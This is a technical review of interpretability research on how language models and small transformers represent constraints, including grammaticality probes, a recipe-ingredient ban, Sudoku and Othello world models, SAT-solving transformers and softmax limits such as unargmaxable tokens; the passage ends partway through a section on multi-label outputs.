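Linear probes can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although dedicated detectors are hard to find. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of the other, a method also used to find directions for truth and impossible events. They used example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested the direction on BLiMP in 25 models. The direction succeeded on a BLiMP set if it was significantly more accurate than one computed from shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. It succeeded on 13% of the 67 sets in the smallest model and 94% in Qwen3-14B.

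The direction measures more than probability. Li and Kim recomputed it using improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and no model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points. Grammaticality directions succeeded in only 11% of tests on other properties of sentences, such as truth or the plausibility of events, compared with 56% when both the training and test sets were about grammar.

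In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on ordinary sentences and on versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On BLiMP, their probe for Gemma-2-9B ranked the grammatical sentence higher in 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the model's own probabilities. The signal also seems to be spread across many neurons, since probes that used only a small random sample of them recovered some of it.

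A grammatical violation can be read from many features together even when no feature is dedicated to it. Suppose 100 features each average 0.2 higher on ungrammatical sentences but vary independently for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a bell curve and both kinds of sentence are equally common, one feature alone classifies 54% of sentences correctly. The sum of all 100 averages 20 higher on ungrammatical sentences, with a standard deviation of 10, so a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies 84% correctly. Removing 15 features, the number Hardy and Padó removed at a time from GPT-2, lowers this only to 82%. It also removes whatever else those features represent, which would disturb the model's processing of grammatical sentences.

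Neither probing study changed any activations, so neither shows that models use the direction. Here, a probe's success can be a poor guide to what the model uses. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that how well a probe recovers a sentence's grammatical structure does not explain how well the model does on BLiMP.

However, there is causal evidence that parts of the computation are shared. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the 1% of a model's units that responded most to each phenomenon, set them to zero, and measured the model's accuracy on BLiMP. Different kinds of agreement relied on overlapping units. This is compatible with Hardy and Padó's result, because a unit can help a model apply agreement rules in every sentence without detecting violations of them.

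### Predicting what a recipe will leave out

A grammar probe is applied to a sentence that already contains the error. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) instead tried to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would comply with a constraint.

The constraint was a ban on garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow it. One learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients, for example butter with olive oil. The other was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. When asked which ingredients they would use for a dish, the trained models avoided all five about 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the original model.

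For the probing experiment, Agarwal recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and labelled each ingredient by whether it was absent from the recipe the model then wrote. Agarwal trained two probes on 900 dishes and tested them on 100 others. One probe was linear, and the other was nonlinear, with an additional layer of 256 ReLU units. The table shows each probe's accuracy in per cent. Brackets show the gain over a baseline of 77.4%, in percentage points.

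| Probe | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 77.4 (0.0) | 79.4 (+2.0) | 81.6 (+4.2) | 68.4 (−9.0) |
| Nonlinear | 77.4 (0.0) | 82.6 (+5.2) | 83.8 (+6.4) | 78.4 (+1.0) |

The best probe's predictions, made before the recipe existed, were 83.8% accurate. But a predictor can do well without using the activations, because some ingredients are absent from nearly all recipes and others from few. The next table compares a predictor that always answers "absent" with one that gives the more common answer for each ingredient.

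| Ingredient | Recipes without it (%) | Accuracy of always "absent" (%) | Accuracy of the more common answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garlic | 19 | 19 | 81 |
| Butter | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Heavy cream | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Soy sauce | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Sugar | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Average | 65.0 | 65.0 | 77.4 |

The best probe scores 18.8 points higher than always answering "absent" and 6.4 points higher than always giving the more common answer for each ingredient. The 6.4-point gain is 32 more correct answers out of 500. Both probes at layer 8 exactly matched the per-ingredient baseline on all five ingredients, so they had learned nothing about individual dishes.

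The linear probe at layer 32, the last layer, did worse than the baseline, although it could have matched the baseline by ignoring the activations. It had 4,096 weights per ingredient and was trained on only 900 dishes, so it may have fitted accidental patterns in the training data. Its score is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from that layer or stored there nonlinearly.

### Constraint or cuisine?

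Nearly all of the 6.4-point gain comes from soy sauce and sugar, where the best probe beat the baseline by 14 and 16 points. Agarwal points out that a recipe may lack soy sauce because of the ban or because the dish never contains it, as with a Scandinavian salmon dish. A probe that recognises the cuisine would do well on soy sauce without detecting any constraint. The constraint therefore accounts for at most 6.4 points of the gain, and possibly none.

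The labels make the second explanation more likely. When asked for an ordinary recipe, the two trained models left out all five ingredients about 94% and 96% of the time. The probed model used garlic in 81% of its recipes, which is incompatible with those rates, so the probe results don't seem to describe a model that was following the ban.

A stronger baseline would be a classifier given only the name of the dish. The choice of baseline mattered in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which used activations from early in a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Adding the activations to a few surface features of the text raised AUROC by 0.243, but the activations beat a classifier based on the words of the prompt and the reasoning so far by only 0.118.

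Asking the model which ingredients it would use worked better than probing it. Its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, 10.4 points above the baseline. The probes read only one token position at four layers, so they may have missed information that the model can use when it answers.

The trained models may also have learned to suppress the names of banned ingredients whoever was cooking, which is simpler than learning a rule about their own cooking. Agarwal draws this conclusion from asking the models what a professional chef would use. The share of dishes for which they named at least one banned ingredient fell from 93% before training to 36% for the version trained on edited recipes and 14% for the one trained with rewards. Suppressing the names would not require the model to represent the ban at the end of the prompt, where the probes tested for it.

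A probe can therefore predict compliance without detecting a constraint, just as a grammar probe can detect a violation even if the model has no dedicated feature for it. To separate the constraint from the cuisine, researchers could test only dishes that normally contain the banned ingredient. Agarwal considers recipes unsuitable for this, because cooks disagree about what belongs in a dish, and suggests computer code instead. A model could learn to avoid an outdated library function, and the task would determine whether that function was relevant. If a probe still predicted avoidance, researchers could remove the probe's direction and see whether the function reappeared in the code. Experiments on the rules of Sudoku have already gone beyond detecting a constraint and shown that a model uses it.

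## The rules of Sudoku

Sudoku has exact rules, so researchers can work out at every step which moves a model should exclude. A transformer trained on the game represents these rules as directions in its activations, and changing the activations along those directions changes its moves. The method comes from earlier work on whether a model trained on the game Othello represents the board.

### Boards inside Othello models

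In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, never the board or the rules, yet its top choice in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games do not explain this, because a copy trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

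Nonlinear probes recovered the board with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, but linear probes for black, white and empty squares did much worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "theirs", where "mine" means the pieces of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were 99% accurate. The labels suit a model that predicts both players' moves, because the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped.

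In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda suggests that the nonlinear probes had been combining two simpler features: "this disc is mine" and "White is to move". A disc is black if exactly one of these is true, and a single threshold cannot compute this exclusive or.

The model also uses these directions to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations towards "mine" or "theirs" to change a disc's colour. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors per position, down from 2.72 without the edit.

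### A transformer trained on Sudoku

These Othello directions describe where the discs are, and the model still has to compute which moves are legal. In Sudoku, researchers have found directions for the constraints themselves. The puzzle has 81 cells, and each row, column and 3×3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. There are 27 of these groups, and every cell belongs to three of them.

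In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer with eight layers and 576-dimensional activations on solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. Each of the model's 729 move tokens represents a digit in a cell, such as "5 in row 1, column 1". Other tokens mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess, the failure of a guess and the completion of the puzzle.

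A conventional program wrote the solutions in three stages:

1. It fills every naked single, a cell in which only one digit is still legal.
2. If there are none, it fills hidden singles. A digit is a hidden single if only one cell in some group can still take it.
3. If there are none of these either, it picks a cell with as few legal digits as possible and guesses. It goes back and tries another digit if the guess leads to a contradiction.

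The program chose at random between equally good moves, so the model could not learn a fixed order of cells. The training recipe largely follows *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025), whose method treats any of several valid next tokens as correct. Kniazev and Fijalkow instead used ordinary next-token training. On 150,000 new puzzles, their model filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of grids.

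### Cells, candidates and groups

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained three sets of linear probes on the activation at the token that ends the clues, before the model has made any moves. They used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing.

| Question | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 0.8 |
| If this cell is empty, is this digit legal in it? | 729 | 1.0 in layers 4–6 |
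| Does this row, column or box already contain this digit? | 243 | 1.0 in the middle layers |

The scores in the last two rows are strict. For legal digits, for example, a cell counts as correct only if the probes are right about all nine digits.

The difference between the first row and the others is surprising because the clues give each cell's contents directly. A single token specifies that row 1, column 1 contains a 5, but finding out whether row 1 contains a 5 requires checking for nine possible tokens. The model has therefore reorganised its input around the groups, and the contents of individual cells have become harder to read.

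The group facts do not determine the contents of the cells. Suppose a board has 5s in row 1, column 1 and in row 2, column 4. If these 5s move to row 2, column 1 and row 1, column 4, the same rows, columns and boxes still contain a 5, so all 243 group facts are unchanged. The 5s also rule out further 5s in the same cells as before. To place the remaining digits, a model needs information about which cells are full, but often doesn't need the digit in each one.

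### Legality as one threshold

For a given digit and cell, let r be 1 if the cell's row already contains the digit and 0 otherwise. Define c for the column and b for the box in the same way. The digit is legal in an empty cell exactly when

r + c + b < 1.

For example, if the row and the box contain a 7 but the column does not, the sum is 2 and the 7 is illegal. A threshold at ½ separates all legal cases from illegal ones. This is the smoke alarm rule with a third cause added and the answer reversed. If the cell must also be empty, we add a fourth term that is 1 when the cell is full, and the rule is still a single threshold.

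If linear probes can recover r, c and b, a linear probe can also recover legality, which explains why both sets of probes reach perfect accuracy in the middle layers. But r, c and b don't determine the contents of a full cell. The digit in the cell is always present in its row, column and box, but other digits can be present in all three too. A probe that chose the digit with the largest r + c + b would have to guess when two digits tied but would still often be right, so an accuracy of 0.8 doesn't require the model to represent individual cells.

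### What the angles should be

The algebra also predicts the angles between the probe directions. Suppose that for each digit the model has one direction per group, and that all these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The direction for "a 3 is legal in this cell" is then

v = −(u_row + u_column + u_box),

where the three vectors represent the presence of a 3 in the cell's row, column and box. Its squared length is 3. The dot product of two such directions equals the number of groups that the two cells share, so their cosine is 0, 1/3 or 2/3. Two different cells can share a row and a box, or a column and a box, but never a row and a column.

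The table shows the average cosines that Kniazev and Fijalkow measured between probes for the same digit.

| Groups shared | Prediction | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Column and box | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Row only | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Box only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
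| None, boxes neither side by side nor stacked | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 |

At layer 6, the overall average cosine is about 0.33 for cells that share one group and 0.65 for cells that share two, almost exactly as predicted. Layers 4 and 8 fit the prediction less well. In the last layer, even cells with no group in common have clearly positive cosines, and the probes for legal digits are also less accurate.

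This arrangement takes fewer dimensions because each of the 729 legality directions is a sum of three of the 243 group directions. The group directions could all be at right angles to one another in 576 dimensions, which are too few for 729 such directions.

However, the labels alone could produce a similar pattern. A 3 in row 7 makes 3 illegal in every other cell in the row, so the labels for those cells tend to agree. A probe for one cell may therefore draw on information about the others. Suppose each group contains the digit 30% of the time, independently of the other groups. The labels of two cells then have a correlation of 0.22 if the cells share one group and 0.54 if they share two. These values are lower than the measured cosines but follow the same order. A more direct test would compare each legality direction with the sum of the three separately measured group directions.

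The group directions are stable from the middle of the network onward. Probes trained on layers 1 to 3 failed on later layers, while those trained on any of layers 4 to 7 worked almost perfectly on the other three. As the grid filled up, the accuracy of the original probes fell towards zero, but their AUROC in layers 4 to 7 stayed at about 1.0. They could therefore still separate present from absent digits almost perfectly, but at a different threshold. Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the change to the growing number of digits present in each group. The probes' scores must also have shifted, since otherwise the old threshold would still have worked.

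### Making a legal move look illegal

To test whether the model uses the group directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 boards on which it was about to make a particular move, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. They then made the activation indicate that row 3, column 5 and the cell's box already contained a 9. If x is the activation before the move, y is the activation after it, and u is a group direction of length 1, the patched activation is

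x′ = x + Σ (u · y − u · x) u,

where the sum covers the three groups. Along each of these directions, x is shifted by the amount that separates it from y. The rest of the activation stays the same, and the cell remains empty in the model's input.

Patching the layer with the largest effect lowered the intended move's score from 16.8 to −7.9. The model's top choice changed in 99.7% of cases, and the new choice was legal on the original board in 72.7%. The share of legal choices was highest, at 76.3%, when the previous layer was patched, and was about 60% for the last two layers. The patch therefore usually, but not always, redirected the model to another reasonable move.

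This is good evidence that the model uses the directions to choose its moves, but weaker evidence that it applies the rule r + c + b < 1, because the patch changed all three terms together. Under that rule, a 9 in the row is enough by itself to make the move illegal. Patching one direction at a time would show whether the model rejects a move because of one conflict or needs several. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching method. Shifting the activation by the same amount along the directions of three unrelated groups would also show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activation at all.

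### Attention heads that check the groups

The attention heads in the middle layers provide some of this missing evidence. Many of them attend mainly to the clues in one box, or in three neighbouring rows or columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs to see which moves each head promotes. For example, the head responsible for a column lowers the score of a 4 in every cell of that column if the column already contains a 4, and raises those scores if it doesn't.

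They then replaced the outputs of three heads with their averages over many puzzles. The table shows how this changed the scores of illegal moves in the region each head covers and in a similar region it does not cover.

| Region covered by the head | Change in that region | Change in the other region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

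Removing the head for rows 7 to 9 raises the odds of an illegal move in those rows about fivefold, relative to a move whose score is unchanged. Each head therefore contributes separately to excluding moves, as expected if the model adds up conflicts from the row, column and box.

The constraint is readable and the model uses it, but these penalties only make illegal moves less likely. Suppose each conflict subtracted 5 points from a move's score. A move with one conflict would still have e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the probability of an otherwise equal legal move, and it would score higher than that legal move if something else raised its score by more than 5 points. Every illegal move also remains in the vocabulary, so the model can still choose one.

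### Combining several rules

Legality needs only one threshold because any single conflict is enough to exclude a digit. Other combinations need more. Consider "(a or b) and (c or d)", and suppose a weighted sum with threshold t could compute it. The rule is true when only a and c are true, and when only b and d are true. It is false when only a and b are true, and when only c and d are true. Therefore:

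- w_a + w_c > t and w_b + w_d > t
- w_a + w_b ≤ t and w_c + w_d ≤ t

Adding the first pair gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d > 2t. Adding the second pair gives w_a + w_b + w_c + w_d ≤ 2t. These two inequalities contradict each other, so no choice of weights works.

Sudoku needs rules of this form. Let a and b mean that the cell's row and column, respectively, contain a 1, and let c and d mean the same for a 2. The combination is then true when the row or column excludes a 1 and the row or column excludes a 2. In a naked single, every digit except one must be excluded this way.

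A smaller Sudoku with the digits 1 to 4 shows the difficulty. Each line of the table describes an empty cell and lists all the digits that appear in its row, column or box.

| Row | Column | Box | Total conflicts | Legal digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |

Both cells have three conflicts, but only the first is a naked single. The model has to count each excluded digit once, however many groups contain it. If s = r + c + b for one digit, the expression s − ReLU(s − 1) does this, because it is 0 when s is 0 and 1 when s is 1, 2 or 3. Adding the results for the four digits gives 3 for the first cell and 1 for the second, so a threshold of 2½ separates them. The full puzzle requires this step for 729 combinations of cell and digit, which a layer with 3,456 neurons can easily handle.

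The same limit applies to the legality of a single move in Othello. A square is legal if it is empty and at least one line of the opponent's discs leads from it to one of the player's own. This rule is an "or" of several "ands", which a single threshold on the contents of the squares generally cannot compute. Nanda found a neuron that seems to detect one of these "ands", an empty square followed along a diagonal by an opponent's disc and then one of the player's own.

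Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for more of these neurons using decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation through a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues then disabled the neurons for one pattern that makes a given square legal. For squares away from the centre, the square's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore help the model apply the rule, but the drop was usually smaller than this, so the model must have other ways of recognising the same moves.

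### Neurons for forced moves

The Sudoku model handles naked singles in two parts. To choose the digit, it only has to add up penalties rather than count exclusions, because the one legal digit has no conflicts and each of the other eight has at least one. Kniazev and Fijalkow checked more than a million naked singles just before the last layer's MLP, and the correct digit already had the highest score of the nine in 98.77% of them.

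The model also has to detect when a cell has exactly one legal digit, which a single threshold on the group facts cannot do. In the last MLP, 91 neurons are active under this condition and inactive otherwise, each for one particular cell. Together they cover all 81 cells, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other 10.

When one of these neurons is active, it raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by almost the same amount and barely changes the scores in other cells. The correct digit, which earlier layers have already selected, stays ahead of the other eight and now also scores higher than moves elsewhere on the board, so the neuron determines which cell is filled.

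Kniazev and Fijalkow tested this on 1,000 boards with two naked singles. They set the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their average values. The score of the correct move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The model can thus still fill one forced cell when it no longer detects that the other is forced.

A neuron applies its activation function to a single weighted sum, so it couldn't detect a naked single just from which digits are present in each group. Some earlier nonlinear step must have counted each excluded digit only once. Kniazev and Fijalkow identified the neurons by when they are active, which doesn't show where that step takes place. They also did not examine how the model finds hidden singles or decides what to guess.

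### A legal move and a solvable puzzle

A move can obey every rule and still make the puzzle impossible. Suppose a move leaves three empty cells in one row that can each take only a 1 or a 2. Two digits cannot fill three cells of the same row, but r + c + b is still 0 for each digit in each of these cells, as the rule requires, so the sum does not reveal the problem.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. In reactive verification, the model only has to backtrack once ordinary deduction has exposed a contradiction, such as an empty cell with no legal digit. In proactive verification, the model has to recognise that a position cannot be completed even though no contradiction has appeared yet. The paper focuses on the first task and leaves the second as an open problem.

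Models can fail even at the first task. Whether to go back depends only on the current position, and a small network that receives only the features of that position solves almost as many of Phua and colleagues' logic problems as possible. However, transformers trained on full records of a search sometimes made different decisions in the same position, depending on how they had reached it. Phua and colleagues prevented this by blocking attention to earlier steps of the search, so the decision could depend only on the original problem and the current position.

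The Sudoku model's training includes guessing and backtracking, so it does not need to predict which legal moves will fail. It can make a legal guess, reach a contradiction several moves later and try another digit. Its success on 97.5% of puzzles is evidence that local rules and search together are usually enough, but not that the model has a direction representing whether a puzzle can still be solved.

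### Transformers that decide satisfiability

The general version of this problem is called satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT formula, such as "(a or b) and (c or d)", is a list of clauses, each of which joins statements or their negations with "or". The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for each statement makes every clause true. In 3-SAT, each clause has three parts, and no known method solves every large instance quickly.

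In *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) designed a transformer that decides 3-SAT by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking. It represents each clause as a vector with one coordinate for each variable and one for each negation. Another vector marks the variables and negations that the guesses so far have not made false. The dot product of the two vectors is the number of variables and negations in the clause that could still be true.

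For example, the model might be given the clauses "A or B or C" and "not-A or not-B or C" and guess that A and B are true. The coordinates stand for A, B, C, not-A, not-B and not-C.

| Vector | Coordinates | Dot product with "still possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Still possible | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | |
| First clause | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Second clause | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0) | 1 |

The second clause can now be true only if C is true, so the model can deduce C. If it had already assumed not-C, the dot product for that clause would be 0, indicating a conflict. In general, the assumptions contradict the formula exactly when the smallest dot product is 0. The dot products are linear, but finding the smallest requires a nonlinear step, which a single attention head can approximate for all the clauses at once.

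The design needs seven layers, and its vectors grow with the number of variables. For p variables, it may write up to p × 2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. Deduction greatly reduces this number. Pan and colleagues built the model and tested it on random formulas with 4 to 20 variables. In these tests, it was always correct and never needed more than 8p × 2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables.

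Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers on sets of 500,000 written solutions. One test set consisted of pairs of formulas that differed in a single token, one satisfiable and the other not, so that a model could not guess the answer from crude statistics of the formula. On every test set, the trained models correctly judged whether a formula was satisfiable for over 99% of new formulas in the same size range as the training data. Every step of the reasoning was valid in 86% to 99% of cases. Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables than in training, so the models had not learned a procedure that works at every size.

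A model can solve small problems without writing out steps. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with two blocks to judge whether formulas with ten two-part clauses and up to five variables can be satisfied. Their analysis indicates that the first block identifies the clauses and the second tests the possible combinations of true and false, at most 32. The model's output layer reads the verdict from the final activation, so the verdict is linearly readable there. With 20 variables, the model would have to test more than a million combinations.

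The model can compute whether a move is legal from three facts about the current board. Whether a formula with hundreds of variables can be satisfied usually depends on many clauses together, and no set of directions removes the need to work through them. A probe for satisfiability can therefore succeed only if the model has already solved the problem or the probe has found a shortcut.

### From Sudoku to language models

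The Sudoku results come from one small model trained on one kind of puzzle. The model's vocabulary is almost entirely moves, the puzzle's rules never change, and all 243 facts about the puzzle's groups fit into the model's activations without overlapping. No fixed set of groups covers the constraints a general language model has to handle, such as those that determine whether a goldfish can drive a lorry. The range of constraints is open-ended, and the model will rarely or never have seen many of them applied.

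Size is probably not the main obstacle. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. This shows what such networks can learn from suitable data, but it is little evidence of what they learn from ordinary text. Nanda says that an Othello model probably has more capacity than its task requires, whereas language models always have less. A model with too little capacity may have to store constraints in overlapping directions or rely on rules of thumb.

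A specialist model can learn its rules during training, while a general model often has to take them from the prompt. To test whether a language model represents legality under the rules it is given, we could give it the same grid twice, first with only the row and column rules and then with the box rule added. If it does, a digit that appears elsewhere in the box but not in the row or column should lower the score for legality only when the prompt includes the box rule.

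## Outputs that the geometry rules out

The Sudoku model gives illegal moves low scores but can still output one. A model's output layer, however, can make some results impossible. For example, a token's output vector may prevent it from getting the highest score under any activation. Similar limits apply to combinations of yes-or-no labels and to the sets of documents that a search system can return. Most of the exclusions found in trained models look like accidents rather than learned rules.

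### Tokens that never score highest

A token's score is w · h, the dot product of its output vector w and the final activation h. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) gives typical model sizes of 1,024 to 16,384 dimensions and 50,000 to 300,000 tokens, so models typically have many more output vectors than dimensions.

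Suppose a model has a one-dimensional hidden state h and three tokens, "cold", "mild" and "hot", with output weights −1, 0.2 and 1. Each token's score is its weight times h. If h is positive, "hot" scores higher than "mild" because h is larger than 0.2h. If h is negative, "cold" has a positive score and "mild" a negative one. If h is 0, all three tie. "Mild" therefore never has the highest score alone.

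The weight of "mild" is a weighted average of the weights of "cold" and "hot", since 0.2 = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1. Multiplying by h shows that the score of "mild" is always 0.4 times the score of "cold" plus 0.6 times the score of "hot", so it can't exceed the larger of those two scores.

The same proof works in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of vectors contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. If a token's vector w lies in the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors wᵢ, then w = Σ λᵢwᵢ for some such weights λᵢ, and

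w · h = Σ λᵢ(wᵢ · h) ≤ the largest wᵢ · h.

Researchers call a token unargmaxable if no activation can give it the highest score. If a token's vector lies outside the convex hull of the other tokens' vectors, a flat boundary separates the vector from the hull, and an activation perpendicular to that boundary and pointing towards the token's side gives the token the highest score.

Some output layers also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. Without biases, making an activation longer without changing its direction never changes which token scores highest, but with biases it can. If "mild" has a bias of 1 and the others have none, "mild" scores highest whenever h is between −0.83 and 1.25. A bias can also prevent a token from ever scoring highest. If only "hot" has a bias, and it is −10, "hot" scores highest only when h is above 12.5, which never happens in a model whose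 activations never exceed 10.

### Never first, but still possible

An unargmaxable token can still have a substantial probability. The table shows the probabilities in the invented model without biases, in per cent.

| h | "cold" | "mild" | "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 69.6 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.2 | 26.6 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 28.4 | 63.1 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 98.2 |

"Mild" is never the most probable token, so greedy decoding never outputs it, but sampling tokens according to their probabilities outputs it about a third of the time when h is 0.2.

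Softmax can't give any token a probability of exactly zero, because e to any power is positive. A token's probability can only approach zero as the differences between scores grow. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that 2k dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a model to divide the probability equally among any k tokens and leave none for the rest, although the model reaches this result only in the limit of infinitely large scores.

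### Searching for unargmaxable tokens

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey proved the convex hull result for language models in 2020 and found evidence of such tokens in small models. Their method was approximate and could not handle bias terms. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) developed an exact search that checks each token, and applied it to 150 public models.

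1. It starts with an activation equal to the token's own output vector, which usually gives that token a high score.
2. If another token scores higher, it finds the boundary on which the two tie and reflects the activation across it. The target token now beats that rival, though it may lose to a different one.
3. It repeats this until the target scores highest or 2,500 steps have passed.
4. If the target has still not won, it uses linear programming, a method for solving many linear inequalities at once. This either finds an activation for which the target wins or proves that none exists with all coordinates between −100 and 100.

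None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unargmaxable token. Most of their tokens were the argmax at the first step. The other 143 models were translation systems.

| Source of the translation models | Models | Dimensions | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 32 | 512 | 13 |
| Edinburgh | 82 | 500 or 512 | 0 |
| Bergamot | 25 | 256 to 1,024 | 0 |
| FAIR | 4 | 1,024 | 0 |

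Most of the affected tokens were single characters or meaningless strings of symbols. The paper reports 307 single characters, but gives the total as 427 in one place and 476 in another. Only two were word stems: "erecti" in the Bulgarian–English model and the capitalized Russian stem of "preliminary" in the English–Russian one. A model can still write these words by joining other tokens, so Grivas and colleagues did not expect translations to suffer.

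A shortage of dimensions doesn't fully explain the result, since some Bergamot models had only 256 dimensions and no affected tokens. Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions for 10,000 tokens with random output vectors. Training must therefore have moved some vectors into the hull in the Helsinki models. Rare tokens were the most vulnerable. Chance also seems to matter, since three Edinburgh models that differed only in their random starting weights had 8, 3 and 366 tokens that needed the exact method.

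These models are now old and small. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) ran the same code on two more transformer language models and again found no unargmaxable tokens. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for today's largest models, although *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to search a commercial model for such tokens without access to its weights.

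### The softmax bottleneck

Even if each token can score highest, the output layer rules out many combinations of scores. For four tokens in two dimensions without biases, at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

The probabilities are also linked. In the invented model, the log-odds of "mild" against "cold" are 1.2h, and those of "hot" against "mild" are 0.8h. The first is always 1.5 times the second, so the model can't change one without changing the other. A model with D dimensions can adjust at most D log-odds independently, however many tokens it has. A table of its log-probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token, has a rank of at most D + 1, so every row is a weighted sum of the same D + 1 or fewer basic rows. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

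Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, even with this limit, two dimensions are enough to give the correct top token in any context and to make its probability as accurate as desired. Any token can come first if, for example, the output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, because each token then scores highest when the activation points in the direction of that token's vector.

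This arrangement does not work in practice. With 300,000 tokens, neighbouring vectors are 0.0012 degrees apart, so an activation would need a length of about 4.6 billion just to make one token e (about 2.7) times as probable as its neighbours.

Godey and Artzi also show that training can fail to find a solution that exists. They trained a transformer with 576-dimensional activations on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. Suitable weights exist for any vocabulary size, but learning became harder as the vocabulary grew from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, and eventually failed at every learning rate they tried. They attribute this to the loss of training signal at the output layer. Training calculates how each token's score should change, then passes this information back through the layer, which compresses it to the D dimensions of the activations. In five families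 of language models, this compression removed 95–99% of the signal's magnitude.

For ordinary text, the limit on probabilities may matter little. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compared models' predictions with how often each token followed a context. When vectors with the same number of dimensions as a model's were chosen freely, they could match these frequencies far better than even the largest trained models did. Most of the error in that sample therefore came from elsewhere in the models, though the result might not hold for a larger sample.

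### Combinations of yes-or-no labels

The restrictions are much more severe when a model has to give several answers at once, as when a hospital system can attach any number of diagnoses to a patient's record. Suppose each diagnosis has a vector w, and the system applies the diagnosis when w · h is positive, where h is the activation. Each diagnosis then divides the activation space in two with a flat boundary through the origin. Together, these boundaries divide the space into regions, and all activations in the same region produce the same set of diagnoses.

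In two dimensions, two labels divide the plane into four regions. The boundary of a third label is a line through the origin that splits two of those regions, making six. Three labels have eight possible patterns, so two of them can never occur.

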